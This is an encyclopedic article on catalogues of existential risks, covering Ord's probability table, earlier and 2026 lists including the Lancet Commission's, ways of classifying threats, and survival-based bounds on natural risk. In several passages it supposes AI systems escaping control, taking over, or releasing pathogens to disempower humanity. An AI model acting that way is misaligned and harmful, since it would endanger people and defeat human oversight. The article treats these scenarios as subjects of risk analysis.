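# Existential risk catalogues: listing, comparing and ranking the threats to humanity

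## What an existential risk catalogue is

An existential risk catalogue is a list of the ways in which humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its prospects. It sorts the threats, most often into natural and human-made ones, and may give each a probability. The entries usually include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The best-known example is a short table in *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

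No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so a figure like that means little until readers know what would count as one and what a probability means for an unprecedented event.

### Existential and global catastrophes

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he allows for three forms of it: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

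The idea of existential risk goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who derived it from a grid in *Existential Risks* (2002). The grid sorts harms by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or, in his term, terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal. A terminal harm does not have to be fatal. Bostrom counts a lifetime in prison as terminal for a person, since it cripples a life beyond repair, and he applies the same reasoning to the species.

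The term "global catastrophic risk" is looser and refers to a risk of very large worldwide harm from which humanity might still recover. Authors set different minimums for how large the harm must be. Three cases show how the two terms differ.

The Black Death, the plague of the fourteenth century, killed 25 to 50% of all Europeans, according to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview about the book. That may have been a tenth of the people then alive, and whether it makes the plague a global catastrophe depends on whose threshold one uses. It was not an existential catastrophe, because the population and its institutions recovered. Bostrom lists the plague with the two world wars among disasters that were "mere ripples" for the species as a whole.

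A war that killed half of humanity, some four billion people today, would be a global catastrophe by any definition. It would also be an existential one if humanity never recovered, but not if the survivors rebuilt, even over many centuries. Bostrom says they might fail because earlier generations have already dug up much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore, but might succeed because a good deal of technical knowledge could outlive the war. Anyone who lists nuclear war in a catalogue therefore has to estimate both the chance of the war and the chance that humanity never recovers from it. The figure in the catalogue is the product of the two, which can be far smaller than the chance of war.

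The last case is a world tyranny, which might kill comparatively few people. Bostrom classes "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as horrible but endurable. The same regime would become an existential catastrophe simply by lasting forever, which it could do if its surveillance were good enough to defeat every revolt. The war would kill by far the most people of the three cases, but only the permanent tyranny certainly meets Ord's definition.

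Some moral philosophers would object to grouping extinction and dystopia together. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create people whose lives are miserable but not good in itself to create people whose lives are happy. On that view, a peaceful extinction might be no loss, while a permanent dystopia would be terrible. A reader who holds it would want separate probabilities for the two outcomes, which Ord's table does not give.

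The definition also affects how a catastrophe is dated. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an existential catastrophe happens when humanity loses its potential, which may be well before anyone dies. If an asteroid were approaching, the catastrophe would happen when people lost their last chance to launch a deflection mission or begin storing enough food. If the climate passed the point of no return this century and ended civilisation in a later one, that would count towards this century's risk.

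### Probability for an event that can happen only once

Compilers of existential risk catalogues treat a probability as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a well-informed person should expect an event given the evidence available now. Another common reading defines probability as a long-run frequency, such as the share of sixes in many throws of a die. That reading is hard to apply to human extinction, which can happen at most once, and nobody can replay the century to count the outcomes.

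Bostrom illustrates this with the first atomic bomb test. Some of the scientists who built the bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because the people who had to decide could not rule out that outcome. Decisions have to rest on what people know at the time, so the subjective risk is the one that matters.

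A risk estimate can therefore change even when nothing in the world has. Ord's talk *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), on how the risks had changed since his book, gives two examples from climate science. Emissions are on course to stay well below the worst of the standard scenarios, partly because governments and firms acted, and this lowered the risk. Over the same years the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowered the estimated risk too, because the worst cases became less credible, but only researchers' knowledge of the climate's sensitivity had changed, not the sensitivity itself.

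Degrees of belief are hard to check. We can score a weather forecaster by taking all the days on which she gave rain a 1 in 6 chance and seeing whether it rained on about a sixth of them. We can't do this for existential catastrophes, because there is no such set of cases and nobody would be left to check a forecast after an extinction. We can only examine the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate, and perhaps the estimator's record on other questions.

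Ord gives numbers anyway because he thinks words are worse. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a book about these risks and call them merely "serious" or "severe". People take a one-in-a-million risk seriously when they put on a seat belt to drive to the shops, so a reader who sees only the word "serious" cannot tell whether the author means a risk of that size or one many thousands of times greater.

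### Ord's table

Table 6.1 in *The Precipice* gives Ord's best estimates of the chance that each source causes an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. Michael Aird compiled a public database of such estimates in 2020, in connection with his work at the research group Convergence Analysis. He gives 2120 as the end of Ord's 100-year period.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance within the next 100 years |
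|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 |
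| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | about 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | about 1 in 50 |
| **Total human-made risk** | about 1 in 6 |
| **Total existential risk** | about 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" artificial intelligence means, roughly, systems that are more capable than people and have goals that do not fit with human flourishing. Other environmental damage includes the exhaustion of critical resources and the loss of biodiversity. Ord lists natural pandemics among the human-made risks, and puts "naturally" in quotation marks, because air travel and other features of modern life have changed how diseases arise and spread. The row for other human-made risks covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes that a spacecraft might bring back from another planet, hostile aliens and extreme physics experiments. Permanent dystopia therefore has no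 row of its own, although it is one of the three forms of existential catastrophe in Ord's definition.

A few rows account for almost all of Ord's total of roughly 17%. Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, breaks it down as ten percentage points for artificial intelligence, three for engineered pandemics, and most of the rest for the unforeseen and "other" rows, which name no specific threat. Fodor thinks Ord greatly overestimates the risks from artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. The total for human-made risks is more than 1,600 times the total for natural ones, and the two rest on different kinds of evidence. For natural risks, Ord could use how long humans have already survived, from which Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derived a formal limit. The human-made figures come from chains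 of judgement about things that have never happened.

Ord asks readers not to treat the figures as objective or precise. In a passage that Aird quotes, he says they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". According to the caption, each could easily be three times higher or lower. The risk from artificial intelligence could then be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and the risk from engineered pandemics anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, so the table doesn't establish which is greater. Artificial intelligence and asteroids differ by a factor of 100,000, which is too large for errors of that size to reverse their order.

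A factor of three is probably too narrow a margin for the speculative rows. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that there is little hard evidence on unprecedented events, and that a reader more sceptical than Ord in response could arrive at a total of 1 in 1,000. That is more than 160 times lower than Ord's 1 in 6, though the two could agree on all the observed facts.

Ord's 1 in 6 already includes the effect of the response he expects from governments and researchers as the dangers become harder to ignore. People also tend to misread it as a forecast of what happens if the world carries on as it is. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his guess for business as usual would be about 1 in 3, though he finds it hard to say exactly what "business as usual" would mean over a century. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which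 humanity will probably take out before the trigger is pulled.

Ord finished the book some time before it appeared in March 2020. In his February 2024 talk, he declined to give new numbers. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he saw no clear direction for pandemics or artificial intelligence. He thought no risk had moved far on a scale as coarse as his.

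### Earlier catalogues

The modern genre is about thirty years old. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed the threats in *The End of the World* (1996) and put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 percent". Bostrom's paper followed in 2002. He ranked the threats roughly by likelihood, put "something unforeseen" on each of his lists, and wrote that it would be misguided to set the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%. A year later the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, gave present civilisation odds "no better than fifty-fifty" of lasting to 2100. Richard Posner, an American judge, brought cost–benefit analysis to the subject in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection by 26 academics in which specialists wrote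 about threats that a single author had previously covered alone. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong attached probabilities to individual threats in a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Ord later compiled a fuller table, using the same definition and period for every row.

The headline estimates are hard to compare because they differ in the period and the outcome they cover. Leslie's 30% covers five centuries. Aird converts it to about 7% per century by spreading the risk evenly, which is less than half of Ord's total. Rees was writing about the survival of present civilisation, which could fall and later recover. Bostrom gave no period for his 25%. The estimates are not independent either, because, as Aird warns, many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers or worked together.

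### What people use catalogues for

The most obvious use of a catalogue is to help decide where money and attention should go. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. According to Wiblin and colleagues, the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty against such weapons, had four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Without an estimate of the risk, it is hard to say how far out of proportion these resources are. To set priorities, a funder needs to know how many people already work on a threat and how much more money would reduce it, as well as its probability.

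Writing the threats down together also makes gaps easier to find. Asteroids are now a standard entry, but scientists didn't confirm that they cause impact craters until 1960, and the Alvarez father-and-son team didn't propose that one had killed the dinosaurs until 1980. A careful catalogue from 1950 might well have left them out. Ord suggested in the same interview that somebody should plot when people discovered each threat, to see whether the discoveries are tailing off. He saw no particular sign that they were, which is some support for assigning a large probability to unforeseen risks.

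Ord reports that one British prime minister quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations, and that The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have built their agenda around existential risks. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) recounts that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh cited Ord's 1 in 6 figure in a speech in Melbourne. The article's headline presents the figure as the chance of extinction, and Wiblin introduced the table to his listeners in the same way, although Ord's figure also covers collapse and dystopia.

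The remaining use is more theoretical. Bostrom distinguishes direct and indirect ways of estimating humanity's prospects. The direct way is to assign a probability to each listed disaster and subtract the sum from one. Indirect ways start from general facts about the universe, such as the fact that astronomers have seen no sign of any other civilisation. Something must make it extremely unlikely that a lifeless planet gives rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. This obstacle is known as the Great Filter. If the filter lies ahead of humanity rather than behind, a catalogue of existential risks is also a list of what it might be.

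## Deciding what goes on the list and how to sort it

Two catalogues from 2026 have 22 entries between them but share only three subjects: climate change, nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence. The compilers had much the same evidence available but used different rules for including a threat, and those rules determined most of each list before anyone estimated a probability.

### Rules for inclusion

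The simplest rule is to take the list from whoever commissioned the assessment. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which told the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency to assess such risks. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and artificial intelligence. These follow the subjects Congress set out, so RAND did not have to justify grouping supervolcanoes with nuclear war. The Act also sets a lower threshold than Ord does. An event counts if it would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide, even if humanity would certainly recover.

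The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) covers five risks: climate change, the collapse of biodiversity, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. The foundation aims to stimulate debate on how states should manage such risks together, and each chapter opens with an overview that includes the existing rules or the lack of them. The foreword calls the five today's most threatening global catastrophic risks but gives no criterion for choosing them. Likelihood was probably not the criterion, because the list includes asteroids but not natural pandemics, which by Ord's figures are a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. An interest in international rules would explain the emphasis on weapons but not the omission of pandemics, which need such rules too. The foundation's 2015 report, by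 Pamlin and Armstrong, had twelve entries, including pandemics, supervolcanoes and a category for uncertain risks.

The longest of the recent lists comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which the medical journal *The Lancet* announced in December 2022. The Commission presented its report at the World Health Summit in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The methods and figures below come from press accounts and the summit's notice of the launch.

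The Commission began with hundreds of potential threats and sorted them into a pyramid with four tiers, according to a passage of the report quoted in Hindustan Times' *Nuclear war, AI-enabled bioweapons could wipe out humanity by 2100*. The top tier holds two threats "with extinction potential" this century: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to develop bioweapons. The second tier holds 15 "major catastrophic threats", which are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. These two tiers make up the Commission's 17 threats, and all the others are in the lower two tiers.

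Arab 48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that a threat had to meet three criteria to be among the 17. The expected harm to health had to be large, there had to be data to model it, and governments had to have a practical way to prevent or reduce it. Smoking is on the list, for example, because health ministers can do something about it. The third criterion reflects the Commission's intended readers. According to UNN's *AI and nuclear conflict named as threats to human extinction by 2100*, which cites the Guardian, Commission member Ibrahim Abubakar said the aim was to tell today's policymakers what they may face and how much they could realistically change.

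*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it judged them too unlikely to matter before 2100, though it accepted that they could in theory cause human extinction. Leaving out asteroids while including malicious AI seems inconsistent with the data test. Astronomers have good data on asteroids from counting them and tracking their orbits, whereas no malicious AI event of global size has ever happened. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* points out that the estimates for AI are theoretical, and the Commission had to rely on expert opinion and forecasters. It seems to have applied the data test loosely to threats it considered likely enough to include.

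The contents of a list also depend on when it is made. IHME (2022), the health-statistics institute directed by the Commission's co-chair Christopher Murray, named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass and antimicrobial resistance as subjects when it announced the project, with room for others that might emerge. AI was not among them, but four years later it was in the top tier. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a podcast with Murray, reports that the Commission also considered mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things) but thought it too early to include. The summary adds that the Commission wants the threats reviewed every year.

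The table compares these three lists with Ord's.

| Threat | Ord (2020) | RAND (2024) | Global Challenges Foundation (2026) | Lancet Commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Under weapons of mass destruction | Yes, with extinction potential |
| Artificial intelligence | Unaligned AI | Yes | In military decisions | Malicious use, with extinction potential |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
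| Natural pandemics | Yes | Under severe pandemics | No | Yes |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes | Under severe pandemics | No separate entry | Under malicious AI, if AI was involved |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervolcanoes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of biodiversity | Under other environmental damage | No | Yes | No |
| Obesity, smoking, low education | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unforeseen threats | Yes | No | No | No |

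Only nuclear war, climate change and AI appear in all four columns, and the AI entries have little in common beyond the technology. Bostrom's 2002 list of extinction scenarios differed again. He left out supervolcanoes, supernovae and the loss of biodiversity because he thought them too unlikely to end intelligent life, but he included the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. He admitted that this might look frivolous next to nuclear war, but nobody had refuted his argument for it, and he thought it would be dishonest to drop an entry merely because it sounded strange.

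### Counting in healthy years

To compare harms as different as famine and high blood pressure, the Lancet Commission used the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost. Researchers add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness or disability, after multiplying the second number by a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death. Dying at 40 instead of 80 counts as 40 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 counts as two.

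The Commission forecasts that each of the 15 threats in the second tier will cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100. According to Anderson, the Commission's other co-chair, Natalia Kanem, said at the launch that Covid-19 had caused about 500 million.

For comparisons between threats, the Commission used a narrower quantity that it calls amenable DALYs. As the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains, this is the gap between two modelled futures for the years 2025 to 2100:

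amenable DALYs = DALYs in a plausible worst scenario − DALYs in a plausible best scenario

*Especialistas identificam 17 ameaças catastróficas à saúde humana*, in Correio do Estado, puts the gap between the worst climate change scenario (4.4°C of warming) and the best (about 1.8°C) at 1.89 billion DALYs. It gives 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict, with about 133 million deaths avoided, and 10.4 billion for malicious AI. Cuts to health aid could cause up to 1.5 billion DALYs, 70% of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

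The press accounts disagree about obesity. Anderson puts it at 23 billion amenable DALYs, more than twice the figure for AI, while CNN describes the two as about the same. One of them is wrong, unless the journalists used different measures.

The choice of measure strongly affects what a catalogue can show. A threat that nobody can do anything about, such as a nearby stellar explosion, scores zero in amenable DALYs, however deadly it is. The Commission's figures are also expected values, so a low probability has already reduced them. A catastrophe that killed eight billion people and took 50 healthy years from each would cause a loss of 400 billion DALYs. The 10.4 billion for malicious AI is less than 3% of that. It can be compared with the figure for obesity because a small chance of an enormous loss can have the same expected value as a near-certain moderate loss.

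DALYs also leave out everyone who would never be born. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would account for almost as many DALYs as one that killed everybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between two such disasters is far greater than the difference between the smaller one and no disaster, because only the larger one ends human history. People who compile existential risk catalogues mostly agree with him. The Commission partly makes up for the omission by putting threats that could end humanity in their own tier at the top of its pyramid. Other threats reach the second tier if their expected toll is large enough.

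### Sorting by outcome

After choosing the entries, the compiler has to sort them, and different schemes suit different purposes. One awkward case, in which somebody uses an AI system to design a new pathogen and then releases it, helps to compare the schemes.

In 2002, Bostrom sorted his scenarios into four classes by outcome. In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a crunch, human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses the chance to reach what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a stage at which technology has radically extended human capacities. In a shriek, humanity reaches that stage but achieves only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value.

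Bostrom classes an engineered pathogen as a bang and ranks it fifth in that class in his rough order of likelihood, just after a badly programmed superintelligence. But it would be a bang only if it killed everyone. If a few million people survived and their descendants never rebuilt, the same release would be a crunch. Sorting by outcome therefore splits a single threat across classes, and nobody knows in what proportions.

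In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the four names with classes based on technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in an irreparably bad form, and in subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects. The new classes are tidier because every existential catastrophe falls into exactly one of them, although the pathogen could still cause either of the first two.

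Ord's three outcomes (extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia) are easier to apply because they do not depend on technological maturity. A reader can picture a collapse without first working out the limits of technology. The pathogen would come under extinction or collapse. It would lead to dystopia only through a long chain of events, for example if governments responded with permanent surveillance.

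A scheme like this helps people judge how bad an event would be and check that a catalogue has not missed a whole type of outcome. It gives little help with prevention. For example, a permanent dictatorship and an AI system with bad goals can both produce a flawed future, but the precautions against them have little in common.

### Sorting by origin and by mechanism

Ord's table separates natural risks from human-made ones. This division mainly reflects a difference in evidence, since only the natural risks come with a long record of human survival. A pathogen designed with AI is clearly a human-made risk.

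Human-made risks divide further into accidents and deliberate acts. Bostrom lists the deliberate and the accidental misuse of nanotechnology separately, but he warns that the distinction can blur. States that deliberately keep nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert create a risk of accidental war. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus to control mice modified mousepox and produced a strain that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They did not intend to make a weapon, but they published the work, which somebody else could use deliberately. A terrorist and a laboratory trying to make a vaccine might both use AI to design the same pathogen.

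Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, describe a threat by the critical system it would push past its limits, the way the harm would spread around the world, and the failures that would keep people from preventing or containing it. The AI-designed pathogen attacks the human body and, if enough workers fall ill, disrupts the systems that supply food and power. It spreads because it copies itself and people travel. The failures might include a company selling DNA without checking the order, an AI developer releasing a model without adequate safeguards, and a government hiding the first cases.

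Sorting by mechanism groups threats that sorting by origin would separate. A supervolcano and a large asteroid are natural threats and a nuclear war is a human one, but each could put enough dust or soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight and ruin harvests. UNN describes this as the Lancet Commission's route from nuclear war to extinction. A reserve of food, or a way of producing it without much sunlight, would help against all three, so either is worth more than any single catalogue entry would suggest.

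### Sorting by layer of defence and by speed

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, start from the points at which people could stop a catastrophe. Prevention keeps it from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is a product:

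P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

If each of the three factors is 1 in 10, the probability of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and halving any one factor lowers it to 1 in 2,000. So even when people have done a great deal to prevent a threat, improving response or resilience may still be an easy way to reduce the risk.

For the AI-designed pathogen, prevention includes safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Response includes early detection, quarantine and vaccines. Resilience might mean isolated communities with their own food. An attack by a hostile AI system that is still operating would begin in much the same way as one where AI only designed the pathogen, but it would require a very different refuge. A remote island that closed its ports in time might escape the virus, but a hostile AI system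 could notice the island and release something else there.

Kasirzadeh sorts AI existential risks by speed in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is an abrupt event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent system that has escaped control. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms interact and weaken institutions until a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

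The AI-designed pathogen fits neither type well. Its release would be sudden, but it wouldn't require an AI system to take over. In an accumulative scenario it might be the final shock, made worse by public distrust of the health authorities and a cyberattack that has disabled hospital computers. Kasirzadeh writes only about AI, but climate change could similarly weaken a society before a war destroyed it. Such a process is hard to include in a catalogue of single events, because none of the smaller harms would qualify for a row by itself.

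### A threat with two causes

The catalogues differ on where to put AI-designed pathogens. RAND treats severe pandemics as one hazard, whether natural or caused by synthetic biology, and discusses AI partly as something that could make the other hazards worse. The Lancet Commission puts AI-enabled bioweapons under the malicious use of AI. Ord has separate rows for engineered pandemics and unaligned AI. The natural reading of his labels is that the classification depends on whose goals the attack serves, so a pathogen that a terrorist designs with an obedient AI system counts as an engineered pandemic, while one that an AI system releases for its own purposes falls under unaligned AI.

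Each of these choices is defensible. A public health agency has to detect and treat an outbreak whatever its origin, so it makes sense to put all pandemics in one category. An AI regulator needs to know everything that could go wrong with a model, including its use by a terrorist. But the different choices make the catalogues hard to compare. The Commission's AI entry covers loss of control as well as misuse, so it corresponds roughly to Ord's row for unaligned AI plus an unknown part of his row for engineered pandemics. Moving that part from one row to the other can also change which threat ranks first.

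The Commission's boundary also seems to leave a gap. According to the list in Hindustan Times, its other pandemic entry covers "naturally occurring pandemics not enabled by AI". A virus that a state weapons programme made with conventional laboratory methods is not naturally occurring and involves no AI, so it fits neither label. States ran biological weapons programmes for decades before AI could have helped them.

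If each cause is credited with the amount by which the total risk would fall without it, the credits can add up to more than the total. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 3%, and two-thirds of it depends on help from AI. Removing the AI help would lower the risk by two percentage points, and perfect biosecurity would lower it by all three. Both figures are correct and useful for deciding what to fund, but they add up to five percentage points, more than the 3% risk being divided.

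If the rows of a catalogue have to add up, the compiler needs to put the shared cases in only one row or give them a row of their own. The compiler can then note under the other heading how much of the risk is counted elsewhere. Ord's table has no such note, so readers have to guess how much his two largest named entries overlap.

### Mixed, overlapping and missing entries

Overlap is a problem well beyond AI and biology. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes passages of the Lancet Commission's report that include AI deploying the weapons among the ways a nuclear conflict could begin. The article also lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI, so the same war could count under both headings. In the second tier, the avoidable harm from climate change includes some from air pollution, according to Correio do Estado,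 and air pollution has its own entry. Adding such entries together would count some deaths twice.

Labels can also mislead. NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* explains the AI entry as the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, which is the ordinary meaning of its label, "malicious use". But Common Dreams quotes the report as including the emergence of an unaligned general AI that seeks to disempower or eliminate people, which could happen without anyone using the system maliciously. A reader who saw only the label would conclude that the Commission had ignored the threat that Ord ranks highest.

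Catalogues also mix causes with outcomes. Ord's row for other human-made risks contains nanotechnology, a possible cause of catastrophe, and dystopia, a form that a catastrophe can take. If a new technology allowed a regime to rule forever, the case would fit either description. The Lancet list is more mixed still, with high blood pressure, a bodily condition, beside income inequality, a feature of whole societies. Obesity raises blood pressure and poverty makes both harder to treat, so these entries are partly stages in the same causal chain.

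Conditions such as inequality do belong somewhere in an account of risk. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that raises the total risk without itself being an existential catastrophe, and his main example is war between great powers. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) separates the hazard that strikes a society from the vulnerability that makes the society easy to harm and the exposure that puts people in the hazard's way. In this scheme, an AI-designed pathogen is a hazard, weak hospitals are a vulnerability, and crowded, closely connected cities are an exposure. A catalogue that lists only hazards can make safety seem to depend entirely on stopping them, when stronger hospitals might protect people just as much.

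A missing row for unforeseen threats is harder to notice than an overlap, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Of the four lists in the table above, only Ord's has such a row. Bostrom thought it foolish to be confident that people had already imagined every significant risk. Mirror life, which has no row of its own in Ord's 2020 table, is evidence for their view. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) warned that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged scientists not to create them.

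The Lancet Commission could hardly have included an unforeseen threat under its own rules, since there would be no data to model and no policy to recommend. That is reasonable in a guide to government spending, but it means the two threats in the top tier may not be the only ways humanity could end this century. A catalogue can include a row for unforeseen threats, but its compiler can put almost any number there and no evidence will show that it is wrong.

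### The dispute over "potential"

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both work on existential risk, object to the definition used in most of these catalogues. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that defining an existential catastrophe as a loss of humanity's potential assumes a view of what humanity ought to become. They trace the dominant view to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines support for enhancing human beings through technology, an ethics that seeks the greatest total welfare, and a strong priority for the far future. A small and unrepresentative group holds these values, and Cremer and Kemp think it should not decide for everyone what counts as an existential catastrophe.

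The objection applies, for example, to a future in which people live for another million years in peace and good health but never advance beyond roughly today's technology. Under Bostrom's 2002 definitions this is a crunch, and under his 2013 definitions it is permanent stagnation. Both put it in the same broad category as extinction, though many people would call it a success. Cremer and Kemp also worry that anyone who counts stagnation as a catastrophe has a reason to press on with dangerous technologies. They recommend that researchers study extinction risk separately from the ethical question of which futures would be good.

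Ord had partly anticipated the complaint. He describes humanity's potential as the set of futures still open to it, and he leaves the choice among them to later generations, who would have time to reflect. He also gives reasons for concern that do not depend on maximising welfare, such as a duty to earlier generations to carry on what they began. Someone could accept both this view of potential and these reasons without wanting humanity to settle the galaxy.

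This reply works better for extinction than for the other two outcomes. Extinction rules out every future for humanity, so nobody has to compare them. A collapse or a dystopia rules out only some, and to say that it has destroyed humanity's potential, Ord must judge that the remaining futures are much worse than the lost ones. That judgement depends on contested values, so the definition is less neutral than it sounds. Someone who thinks industrial civilisation was a mistake, for example, would judge some collapses differently.

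In the 2013 paper, Bostrom answers that people do not know what is ultimately worth pursuing but may understand it better later, so they have reason to preserve humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it learns. This gives even someone who dislikes his vision of the future a reason not to rule it out permanently. But keeping every option open is dangerous if some of them involve technologies that could kill everyone, and the argument does not settle how much danger to accept to keep them open.

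The objection raises real dispute only about stagnation, some kinds of collapse and some kinds of dystopia. Nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and hostile AI could all cause extinction or kill billions, which is terrible on nearly any view of ethics, if only because of the people who would die. Dropping "potential" from the definition altogether could remove a permanent worldwide tyranny from the list, which few critics of the definition want.

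Separate columns for extinction, collapse and dystopia would answer much of the objection. Readers who reject the idea of lost potential could use only the first column, and those who accept it could add the three together. The Lancet Commission doesn't use the idea, but its disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) also depend on value judgements, such as how a year of severe depression compares with a year of blindness.

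## Estimating natural risks from the record of survival

An estimate that adds up the known natural hazards may leave out undiscovered ones. Using the record of human survival avoids this problem, because humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and every undiscovered natural hazard for at least 200,000 years without dying out. If the total risk of extinction from these hazards were high, surviving that long would have been extremely unlikely.

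### The upper bound

Suppose natural causes have the same small chance, m, of wiping out humanity in every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − m, and the chance of surviving T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, which is very close to

P(surviving T years) = e^(−mT)

This shrinks quickly as m grows. If the risk had been 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been about 1 in 540 million.

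Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set T at 200,000 years, roughly the age of anatomically modern human fossils found in Ethiopia. They then worked out how high m could be before humanity's survival became too lucky to believe. If survival had at least a one-in-a-million chance, then

e^(−200,000m) ≥ 1/1,000,000, so m ≤ ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 0.000069

If humanity's survival so far had at least a one-in-a-million chance, the natural extinction risk is at most about 1 in 14,000 per year, or 1 in 145 per century. Assuming at least a one-in-ten chance replaces ln(1,000,000) with ln(10) in the calculation and lowers the limit to about 1 in 87,000 per year, or 1 in 870 per century. The first limit is very hard to doubt, but it is too loose to be as useful as the second. The second is less secure because events with a one-in-ten chance happen often.

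The limits also depend on when the record starts. The table converts the paper's figures to centuries.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Limit per century if survival had at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance | Limit per century if survival had at least a 1 in 10 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 145 | 1 in 870 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 1,400 |
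| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 2,600 |
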